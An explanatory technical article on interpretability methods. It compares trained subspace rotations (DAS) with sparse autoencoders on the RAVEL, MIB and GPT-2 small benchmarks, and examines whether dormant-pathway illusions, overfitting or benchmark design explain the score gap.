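# Do dormant pathways and overfitting explain why supervised subspace methods outscore sparse autoencoders?

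## Trained rotations, sparse autoencoders and the disputed gap between them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs internally. Much of the field assumes that a language model represents a concept, such as the country a city lies in, along one or a few directions in its internal vectors. Researchers have two popular methods for finding those directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the vectors until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates makes the model produce a chosen output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from the vectors alone, without being trained for a particular task. On several benchmarks, DAS is better at changing one concept while leaving the others in place. Researchers disagree about how much of that advantage comes from a fault in SAEs and how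 much from the way DAS gets its scores.

### Changing a city's country inside a model

Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". A researcher wants to find the part of the model that encodes the country. The search succeeds if altering that part changes the first answer to "Japan" while the second remains "French". *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such tests, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

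The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. Each layer adds to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In Llama2-7B, the model Huang and colleagues used, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, while an MLP works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W_{out}$, whose output is added to the residual stream. The numbers that $W_{out}$ multiplies are the MLP's hidden activations. They affect the rest of the model only through $W_{out}$, so a change to them that $W_{out}$ maps to zero has no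 effect on the rest of the model.

To test where the model represents the country, researchers use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They first run the model on a source input, say "Tokyo is a large city", and record the state at one site, such as the residual stream after a given layer at the last token of the city's name. They then run the model on the base input, "Paris is in the country of", replace all or part of the state at the matching site with the recorded values, and let the model finish its answer. Unlike zeros or noise, the inserted values are ones the model actually produces. But when only part of the state is replaced, the resulting mixture of Paris and Tokyo may be a vector that no text would produce, and much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

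Whole-state patching replaces everything at the site. It involves no learning and gives a simple measure of how much the site matters to the answer, but it cannot separate concepts. If the site carries both a city's country and its language, patching in Tokyo's state transfers both.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It requires a hypothesis, written as a small causal model $\mathcal{H}$ with a variable for each concept. For cities, $\mathcal{H}$ looks up whichever attribute the prompt mentions. Swap its country variable from Paris to Tokyo, and it returns "Japan" on the country prompt and "French" on the language prompt. Over $n$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

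$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{output of the patched network} = \text{output of the patched } \mathcal{H}\big].$$

Huang and colleagues report the two halves separately. Their "Cause" score is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes as it should, and their "Iso" score is the share of other prompts on which the answer stays the same. The "Disentangle" score is the average of the two.

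Huang and colleagues could not cleanly separate country from language in Llama2-7B with any of the five supervised methods they tried, though they could separate language from continent. A method can therefore fall short of a perfect score because the model itself links the two facts.

### Features learned from outputs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS because a concept need not line up with individual neurons, the single coordinates of a state. Suppose a made-up state has only two neurons, with country represented along the direction $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and language along $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. Paris has the value 1 on both, and Tokyo has the value 3 for country and 2 for language. The Paris state is then $(0.2,\ 1.4)$ and the Tokyo state is $(1.2,\ 3.4)$. The goal is to change the country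 value of the Paris state to 3 and keep its language value at 1. Copying Tokyo's first neuron into Paris gives $(1.2,\ 1.4)$, which has a country value of 1.8 and a language value of 0.4, so both are wrong. Adding to Paris only the part of the difference between the two states that lies along the country direction gives $(1.8,\ 2.6)$, which has the intended values.

DAS performs this second operation in a large space where nobody knows the direction beforehand. It rotates the state, swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates for the source's values, and rotates back. In practice one need only learn the $k$ directions involved. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $W$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and the patched state is

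$$h' = h_b + W^\top W\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states. The product $W^\top W$ projects onto the learned subspace, so the formula adds to the Paris state whatever part of the Tokyo-minus-Paris difference falls inside that subspace. If $k$ equals the full dimension, the operation is whole-state patching.

Gradient descent chooses $W$ by minimising a cross-entropy loss,

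$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y \mid b,\ h \leftarrow h'\big),$$

where $y$ is the answer that the causal model predicts after its own swap. The network's weights stay frozen; only the subspace changes. Nothing in this loss refers to how the network gets from the patched state to the answer. Any subspace that raises the probability of "Japan" lowers the loss.

The choice of training pairs matters too. Huang and colleagues trained plain DAS only on prompts where the answer should change, so the loss doesn't penalize a rotation that also turns "French" into "Japanese". Their multi-task version adds a loss term for prompts about the other attributes, with the base's original answer as the target. The researcher must also choose $k$, the number of directions in the subspace. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions out of 4,096, and the larger settings did better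 for most attributes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed Boundless DAS for a 7-billion-parameter model in *Interpretability at Scale*. It learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

### Features learned from reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder starts from the states and never looks at a task. Its encoder turns a state $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from them:

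$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each state with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the second term and instead kept only a fixed number of the largest activations. Dictionary sizes vary widely. Huang and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16,384 features, while Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on states from GPT-4.

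A finished dictionary has no labels, so someone still has to decide which features stand for the country. The common answer is a learned mask, which benchmarks abbreviate DBM. It assigns one adjustable number $m_i$ to each feature and blends the two inputs accordingly,

$$f'_i = \big(1-\sigma(m_i/T)\big)\, f_i(b) + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i(s),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes its argument to between 0 and 1. As the temperature $T$ falls during training, each feature snaps to "keep Paris" or "take Tokyo". The same procedure works on neurons or on principal components (the directions along which the states vary most).

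Because reconstruction is imperfect, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares DAS with masks over several kinds of feature, add the base's reconstruction error back in after the swap. A line of algebra then puts the SAE intervention in the same form as DAS:

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} \big(f_i(s) - f_i(b)\big)\, d_i ,$$

with $d_i$ the dictionary direction of feature $i$. Both methods add to the Paris state some change computed from Paris and Tokyo. DAS may choose any directions it likes, while the mask must choose from the dictionary. It also follows that whatever the SAE failed to capture about Tokyo never moves. If part of the country information sits in the reconstruction error, that part stays French.

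Supervised subspace methods learn directions from the model's outputs, while SAEs learn them from reconstruction. Labels are involved in both cases, so the common description of the comparison as supervised against unsupervised is only half right. Mueller and colleagues train the mask on the causal model's answers, just as they train DAS, and Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) do the same in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Huang and colleagues select SAE features with a classifier trained to predict the attribute. Their results table lists the SAE's supervision as "None", which is true of the dictionary but not of the selection. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) more accurately calls the SAE approach a "two-stage alternative" to training on counterfactual outputs.

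The methods also differ in how many parameters they fit. A mask over 16,384 features has 16,384 parameters, while a subspace of 512 directions in a 4,096-dimensional state has about two million, or somewhat fewer because the directions must be orthogonal. This difference alone would make some advantage for DAS unsurprising.

### Three explanations of the gap

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was best at isolating known variables and that SAE features did no better than plain neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger had earlier found much the same in a smaller model. There are three candidate explanations.

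The usual explanation, which takes the DAS score at face value, is that sparse autoencoders lack the right features. Chaudhary and Geiger argue that high DAS accuracy shows GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for a city's country and its continent. An SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could match DAS, but the ones they tested did not. Training could miss such features because leaving out a direction along which states vary little adds little reconstruction error, however strongly the output depends on that direction. Gao and colleagues concede that reconstruction and sparsity are not the real aim. They point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature could reconstruct every state perfectly while revealing no structure.

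If this explanation is right, SAEs should also perform poorly in tests that don't compare them with a trained rotation. The subspaces that DAS finds should agree with what researchers have established about a circuit by other methods, and better SAE dictionaries should narrow the gap without any change to DAS.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a trained subspace can produce the desired answer by activating a pathway that the model leaves idle on the inputs in question. More broadly, a rotation might push the output further than the site's ordinary contents ever do. The DAS loss allows this because it scores only the answer. A mask is trained with the same loss, so it could in principle have the same problem, but it can only select from the directions it is given.

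If a rotation exploits an idle pathway, it should succeed at sites where patching the whole state does little, and its effect should shrink once researchers remove the part of the subspace that nothing downstream reads. The comparison with whole-state patching only makes sense on prompts where the answer should change. Whole-state patching fails by design on the language prompts, so beating its combined score is not evidence that a rotation uses an idle pathway. If idle pathways explain the gap, the effect should also be larger in MLP hidden activations, where $W_{out}$ discards many directions, than in the residual stream. The city benchmarks take their measurements in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as less prone to the problem. This is an early reason to doubt that idle pathways account for most of the gap.

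DAS has millions of adjustable parameters, so its rotation may overfit, learning the training pairs and little else. For one variable in the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues trained a subspace spanning half the dimensions of the residual stream on roughly 300 examples. If the rotation overfits, performance should drop from training to held-out data, the drop should be larger with larger subspaces and smaller training sets, and DAS should have some success at fitting arbitrary labels.

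The two studies held out different things from training. Chaudhary and Geiger drew 1,600 pairs for each attribute from 40 cities and split the pairs at random, so most cities in the test pairs will also have appeared in training. Huang and colleagues held out whole prompt templates in one setting and whole cities in another, where a method that had only memorised the training cities would fail.

The three explanations can all be true at once. A rotation might find the direction the model actually uses for countries, gain some extra effect through a dormant pathway, and fit a few quirks of its training cities, while the SAE splits country information across features that no mask can recombine. Evidence against one explanation also may not count against the others. Good performance on unseen cities is evidence against overfitting but not against dormant pathways, since an intervention that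 uses such a pathway for Paris may work equally well for Lima. Similarly, an inflated DAS score would not show that the SAE represents countries well, because its dictionary could still be missing that information.

The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report substantial improvements on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark from methods that replace the rotation with a non-linear map. These higher scores do not resolve the dispute, because such a map might reach a variable that no linear subspace holds, but it also has more ways to force an output and more capacity to memorise.

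## Benchmark scores for trained rotations and sparse autoencoders

DAS beats SAE features in most comparisons on three benchmarks. On RAVEL, the best version of DAS leads by 12 to 19 points out of 100. In GPT-2 small, DAS leads the best of four SAEs by 21 to 26 points. On MIB, results range from a 28-point lead for DAS to a 9-point deficit. Atticus Geiger, first author of the paper that introduced DAS, is an author of all three studies, so the people running DAS knew it well.

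### RAVEL

Huang and colleagues began with 3,552 cities and kept the 800 whose attributes Llama2-7B predicted most accurately. The model completes 97% of the prompts about those cities correctly. Some prompts are sentences, and others are partial data records that give the city and leave the country blank. A source input can be another such prompt or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city. They patch the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, after layer 16 for cities and after layer 7 for the other four kinds of entity.

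Neither the Cause score nor the Iso score is very informative alone. Whole-state patching transfers every attribute at once, so if it worked perfectly, its Cause score would be 100 and its Iso score would be near 0. The Iso score wouldn't be exactly 0 because some pairs of cities share a language or a continent. The Disentangle score, which is the average of the two, would be about 50. An intervention that changes nothing also gets about 50, because its Cause score is near 0 and its Iso score is near 100. So only a Disentangle score well above 50 is evidence that a method has separated the attributes.

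| Method | Labels used | Unseen entities | Unseen prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Attribute values | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | Attribute values | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on neurons | Desired outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | Desired outputs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
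| DAS | Desired outputs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Desired outputs | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These are Disentangle scores averaged over the five kinds of entity. The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Whole-state patching scores below 50 in practice, probably in part because the patch covers only one token, so the earlier tokens of a longer name keep their original states.

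The SAE's score of 48.6 is roughly what an unmodified model would get. On unseen cities, the SAE averages 82 on Iso and only 24 on Cause, so the selected features usually had too little effect. For language, the swap produced the intended answer 5% of the time. The exception was country, where the swap changed the answer in 70% of cases but left the other attributes unchanged in only 40%.

On the same cities, plain DAS reaches a Cause score of 73, but its Iso score of 51 is far below the SAE's. Only multi-task DAS, whose training loss also penalises unwanted changes, beats the SAE on both scores, with 57 for Cause and 90 for Iso. Huang and colleagues also found that swapping a subspace with more dimensions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

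The gap in the averages almost closes on unseen verbs, where multi-task DAS scores 49.5 and the SAE 48.1. When the goal was to change only the past tense, multi-task DAS succeeded 1.2% of the time and mostly left the verb's other attributes alone. The SAE features succeeded 87% of the time but also changed most of the other attributes, so neither method isolated the past tense. Each verb has its own past tense, whereas many cities share a country, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a subspace learned from some verbs does not work for others.

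Multi-task DAS leads the SAE by 11.5 points on unseen entities and by 18.8 points on unseen templates, where the entities appeared in training. Some of the larger lead may therefore come from training on those entities.

The RAVEL result is weaker evidence about SAEs in general than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues selected SAE features with an attribute classifier, which picks features that correlate with the country whether or not the model uses them. The adversarial probe relies on the same kind of label and scores almost the same as the SAE on unseen entities, while every method trained on the model's outputs scores higher. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the SAE's dictionary was poor or the features were poorly chosen from it. The dictionary was also trained on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity, and the intervention replaced the model's state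 with an imperfect reconstruction. Huang and colleagues warn that a larger reconstruction loss makes the method less faithful to the model.

### Four SAEs in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger dealt with the selection problem by training a mask on the desired outputs for every set of features, whether neurons, SAE features or rotated coordinates. They also made the task easy. Each prompt contains five worked examples, each city's name is a single token, and GPT-2 small can already give the country and continent of all 40 cities. The intervention must change one of those two facts and preserve the other.

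All four SAEs came from other developers. OpenAI's, from Gao and colleagues, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Joseph Bloom's uses the standard reconstruction and sparsity loss. Apollo's two "end-to-end" SAEs add a loss term that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities when the reconstruction replaces the original state. One of them, labelled "downstream" below, also has a penalty on changes to later layers' states.

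| Features | Change country, layer 1 | Change continent, layer 1 | Change country, layer 5 | Change continent, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 95 | 88–90 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 | 47–56 | 77–86 |
| Apollo end-to-end SAE | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 | 35–67 | 61–83 |
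| Apollo downstream SAE | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 | 0–1 | 76–84 |

The first four numeric columns are Disentangle scores. The last two give the percentage of the model's knowledge of the cities that remains when the reconstruction replaces the state and nothing is swapped. The ranges cover the two sets of prompts.

DAS does well on both halves of the task. At layer 1 it changes the country correctly in 94% of cases and preserves the continent in 93%. Its score stays near 95 for the first seven layers, then declines as the model moves information about the city to other tokens.

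The neuron scores of about 72 may reflect almost no separation between country and continent. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swaps 89% of the neurons, and the country answer is then right 96% of the time and the continent answer 46%. To change the continent, it swaps 12% of the neurons, and the country answer is right 97% of the time and the continent answer 48%. Swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give similar results if a little under half of the city pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE has nearly the same profile. If this reading is right, a score in the low seventies is close to the floor for this test, and the 21-point gap between DAS and the best SAE is more serious than it sounds.

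Reconstruction error explains some of the other SAEs' low scores. At layer 1, Bloom's reconstruction destroys about half of the model's knowledge before any swap, and no mask can recover it. The same problem seems to affect the OpenAI SAE mildly at layer 5, where its country accuracies of 88% and 91% almost match the 88% and 90% of knowledge that its reconstruction preserves.

The Apollo downstream SAE's reconstruction at layer 1 leaves at most 1% of the knowledge intact, so an intervention built on it should fail almost every time. Yet the country answer after intervention is right in 82% to 86% of cases. Unless this discrepancy is explained, that SAE's layer 1 scores deserve little weight.

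### MIB

Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after each swap, so an SAE no longer loses points simply for reconstructing the state imperfectly. MIB also covers more kinds of reasoning and more models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. It concentrates on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time.

Besides RAVEL's cities, the tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, grade-school science questions and indirect object identification. The arithmetic variable is whether to carry a one. The colour questions have two variables, the position of the correct answer in the list and the letter the model should output. RAVEL has 100,000 training examples, 16,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The colour task has only 110 for training and 50 in each of its validation, public test and private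 test sets, so a difference of a few points on this task can reflect only a few answers.

Indirect object identification means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". MIB scores this task by the squared distance between logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, so pushing "Mary" either too far or not far enough above "John" worsens the score. The other tasks use interchange intervention accuracy, which is unaffected by the size of the push once the right token ranks first. All the scores below are accuracies, so they don't penalize overshooting.

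*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports the following baselines. Each cell shows the average score over layers, followed by the score at the best layer.

| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on principal components | Mask on SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 / 85 | 66 / 71 | 63 / 70 | 64 / 72 | 48 / 62 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 / 67 | 53 / 65 | 47 / 53 | 49 / 56 | 49 / 57 |
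| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 / 70 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 45 / 56 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 62 / 74 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 / 64 | 53 / 59 | 48 / 54 | 50 / 57 | 47 / 53 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 53 / 57 | 55 / 57 | 47 / 57 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 / 35 | 33 / 43 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 44 | 29 / 35 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 37 / 56 | 38 / 55 | 35 / 45 |
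| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 77 / 93 | 63 / 84 | 52 / 81 | 51 / 65 | 44 / 77 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 74 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
| Answer position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 / 100 | 60 / 99 | 54 / 100 | – | 49 / 99 |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 / 97 | 84 / 99 | 57 / 96 | 73 / 90 | 61 / 100 |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 65 / 99 | 80 / 99 | 77 / 100 |
| Answer letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 / 95 | 46 / 94 | 22 / 76 | – | 35 / 99 |

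On the city tasks, DAS leads the SAE mask by 7 to 13 points at the best layer. The margin is smaller than in GPT-2 small, partly because DAS does worse. It scores 64 for country in Llama-3.1, which is far from a clean separation. For country and language, the SAE mask gains little over swapping the whole state, and for country in Gemma-2 it gains nothing.

The gaps are widest for the position of the correct answer, where DAS leads by 26 and 28 points. At their best layers, the SAE masks score below whole-state patching, 65 against 77 in Gemma-2 and 65 against 68 in Llama-3.1. Selecting every neuron reproduces whole-state patching, but selecting every SAE feature does not, because the base input's reconstruction error stays in place. Some of the information about position may therefore be in the part of the state that the SAE fails to capture, which would support the usual explanation of the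 gap. Poor mask training could also cause the shortfall. In Qwen-2.5, for example, the neuron mask scores only 94 for the answer letter, although swapping every neuron would have given 99.

The ranking reverses for arithmetic in Gemma-2, where DAS scores 35, no better than whole-state patching, while the masks on SAE features and principal components score 44. DAS could have learned the subspace spanned by any set of principal components, given enough dimensions. So either training must have failed to find a better solution, or the subspace must have been too small to contain it. A DAS score is therefore not an upper limit on what an intervention at the site can achieve, although Chaudhary and Geiger call DAS a "skyline", meaning a ceiling against which to judge other features.

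### Featurizers that beat DAS

Results from the 2025 shared task are a second reason to doubt that ceiling. One team entered two extensions of DAS for locating variables. The simpler one passes the rotated features through tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small MLP. On cities in Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the best-layer score from 64 to 79 for country, from 70 to 79 for language and from 83 to 89 for continent. For country, that widened the gap with SAE features from 7 points to 22. The MLP version did about as well as the simpler one.

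The gains were small or absent in some cases. The simpler version and DAS both scored 65 on the carry variable in Llama-3.1, and improvements on the multiple-choice task were at most a few points. The team submitted nothing for indirect object identification, the task where overshooting would have lowered its score.

The meaning of the higher scores depends on whether a non-linear step remains at test time. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the MLP operates only during training. If the final intervention is then an ordinary swap of rotated coordinates, the scores show that a better linear subspace existed and that plain DAS failed to find it. If a non-linear step remains, the featurizer may be computing the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The organisers take this second possibility seriously and call for more controls. The simple version does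 as well as the MLP on cities, which is mildly reassuring because the simple version has less capacity to compute the variable itself.

### Differences in design

The three benchmarks and the shared task differ in ways that affect how far their SAE scores reflect the dictionaries themselves.

| Study | Supervision for DAS and neuron masks | Supervision for selecting SAE features | SAE reconstruction error | Site |
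|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Outputs that should change; multi-task versions add outputs that should not | Attribute values, through a classifier | Uncorrected | Residual stream, last token of the entity |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Both kinds of output | Both kinds of output, through a mask | Apparently uncorrected | Residual stream, city token |
| Mueller and colleagues | Outputs the causal model predicts | The same outputs, through a mask | Added back | Residual stream for the scores by layer; the framework also allows attention-head outputs |
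| *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* | The same outputs, with a non-linear step in training for the new methods | Same as MIB | Same as MIB | Same as MIB |

Whole-state patching needs no labels in any of the three benchmarks. MIB treats SAEs most fairly, since it corrects for reconstruction error and trains the feature selection on the same outputs as DAS. DAS still outscores SAEs on most variables in MIB, so the gap does not come only from the disadvantages SAEs had in the earlier studies.

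Even so, an accuracy score depends only on which token the model produces. A rotation that changes the direction in which GPT-2 small stores a city's country can score 94, but so can one that produces "Japan" through a normally dormant pathway. Requiring the continent to stay fixed rules out a rotation that pushes the model towards "Japan" on every prompt, but not one that does so only on prompts asking for the country.

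The answer letter in Gemma-2 illustrates the ambiguity. At the best layer, whole-state patching scores 100 and DAS scores 97. Averaged over layers, whole-state patching drops to 61 while DAS stays at 95, so DAS must produce the right letter at many layers where replacing the entire state does not. Whole-state patching may fail at those layers because it also carries over the answer's position, which DAS leaves behind. Or the state may not contain the letter yet, in which case the rotation is producing it from something else. Both explanations fit the accuracies, so deciding between them requires tracing the patched vector's effects through later layers.

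## How a rotation can succeed through a direction the model leaves idle

A trained rotation can make a model answer "Japan" at a site that plays no part in how the model recalls countries. Makelov and colleagues showed why with some short linear algebra, which needs only a single direction. Write $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ for the Tokyo state minus the Paris state. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one is the smallest case of the DAS formula:

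$$h' = h_b + (v^\top \Delta)\,v .$$

The patch moves the state along $v$ by $v^\top\Delta$, the amount by which the two inputs differ along $v$. The answer changes only if the inputs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to movement along $v$. A direction in which the model stores the country meets both conditions. A mixture of two unrelated directions can also meet both, even if one direction meets only the first condition and the other meets only the second.

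### Half disconnected and half dormant

Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if it can take any value without changing the model's output. In an MLP's hidden activations, every direction that $W_{out}$ maps to zero is disconnected. A direction is dormant if swapping in its value from another task input barely changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially.

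Let $n$ be a disconnected direction and $r$ a dormant one, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Suppose Paris and Tokyo differ by $c$ along $n$ and do not differ along $r$. Patching along $n$ alone moves the state, but $W_{out}$ discards the movement. Patching along $r$ alone moves nothing, because the two cities have the same value there. Now patch along a mixture of the two:

$$v = n\cos\alpha + r\sin\alpha .$$

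The difference along $v$ is $c\cos\alpha$, and all of it comes from $n$. The patch then moves the state by this amount along the whole of $v$, including the part of $v$ that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h_b + c\cos^2\!\alpha\; n + c\cos\alpha\sin\alpha\; r .$$

$W_{out}$ removes the term in $n$, which leaves

$$W_{out}h' = W_{out}h_b + c\cos\alpha\sin\alpha\; W_{out}r .$$

The patch has moved the MLP's output along $W_{out}r$, although the Paris and Tokyo runs do not differ along $r$. If that movement favours "Japan", the patch succeeds.

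Equal weights give the largest movement along $r$, because the factor $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ equals $\tfrac12\sin 2\alpha$, which peaks at 45 degrees. At that angle the state moves by $c/2$. With more weight on $n$, the patch picks up more of the difference between the cities but converts less of it into movement along $r$. More weight on $r$ does the opposite. Training does not have to find the exact balance, since the movement at 30 degrees is still 87% of the maximum. Makelov and colleagues prove the result for a strictly dormant direction, along which every input has the same value. Their proof concerns the distance moved along $r$, and a real network's output need not grow in proportion to that distance.

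The same effect can occur in larger subspaces. Patching the plane spanned by $v$ and any direction along which the inputs barely differ does almost the same thing as patching $v$, because the extra direction adds almost no change. A state with thousands of dimensions is likely to have many such directions, and adding enough of them to $v$ can give a 512-dimensional subspace that contains the same mixture.

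Makelov and colleagues expect suitable pairs of directions in almost any MLP that lies between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so it must discard at least 2,304 dimensions. The message passes through the residual stream, so the MLP's input already distinguishes the two cases. They argue that some of this distinction survives the nonlinearity and ends up in the discarded dimensions, which supplies $n$. Since $W_{out}$ has full rank, some hidden direction produces the output vector that later layers respond to, and this direction can serve as $r$ if the MLP ordinarily leaves it idle. Neither step requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task.

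### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network small enough to compute by hand. It multiplies a number $x$ by the write weights $(1, 0, 1)$ to get three hidden units, then combines those units using the read weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$, so the network copies its input. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always zero, but would affect the output if its value changed. The third unit varies with the input and determines the output.

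With $x = 1$ as the base and $x' = 5$ as the source, the base state is $(1, 0, 1)$, the source state is $(5, 0, 5)$, and $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. A successful patch makes the network output 5.

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
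| Direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ mixes the first two units equally. The inputs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along it, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base state. The second unit rises to 2, which the read weight doubles to 4, and the third unit still contributes its original 1. The output is therefore 5, the same as patching the third unit would give, although this patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

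The last row, which follows from the same weights, shows why patching the whole state hides the effect. Patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ lowers the second unit by exactly as much as patching along its partner direction raises it. Patching the whole state makes both changes at once, so they cancel.

The cancellation also allows a different reading, in which the hidden layer contains two mixed directions that both carry $x$ and make opposite contributions to the output, rather than two idle units and one working unit. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely for MLPs in real models because they doubt that a network would learn many strong features that almost exactly cancel. Their argument that such mixed directions exist also doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned, and they found such directions in GPT-2 small even after replacing an MLP's weights with random ones. If every such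 direction were a real feature, almost every MLP on the path would be taking part in the task, whereas researchers usually find that only a few components matter.

In the toy network itself, nothing favours one reading over the other. Makelov and colleagues admit that their labels for the three units are artificial, and they show this by choosing new axes for the hidden layer:

$$\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \frac{(-1, 1, -2)}{\sqrt6}, \qquad \frac{(-1, 1, 1)}{\sqrt3}.$$

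Along these axes, the supposedly illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ carries the signal from input to output. The second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant, and the original third unit is now a mixture of those two axes, with weights of about −0.82 and 0.58. The rotation has swapped which of the two directions looks illusory without changing anything the network computes.

Their defence is that real models are divided into components. To make an illusory MLP direction look like the real carrier of the signal, one would have to rotate MLP activations together with residual-stream activations, and attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. This defence seems reasonable, but it makes "idle" relative to how the model is divided. Within one component, one cannot tell from the coordinates alone which direction really carries the signal.

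### The dispute over the null space

To test whether a patch relies on variation that $W_{out}$ discards, Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into two parts, $v = v_n + v_r$. The part $v_n$ lies in the null space of $W_{out}$, the set of directions that $W_{out}$ maps to zero, and $v_r$ lies in its row space, the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. They then patch along $v_r$ alone. If the patch's effect survives, $v_n$ was not needed, but if it mostly disappears, the original patch relied on $v_n$.

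Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that good explanations can fail this test too. The two sides overlap: Atticus Geiger is an author of the reply and also joined Makelov and colleagues for the 2024 conference version of their paper. The reply begins by writing out what a patch along $v$ adds to the MLP's output:

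$$(v_n^\top\Delta)\,W_{out}v_r \;+\; (v_r^\top\Delta)\,W_{out}v_r .$$

Both terms act on the output through $v_r$, since $W_{out}$ discards $v_n$, but they differ in what determines the size of the movement. In the left-hand term, it is variation in the null space, the source Makelov and colleagues distrust.

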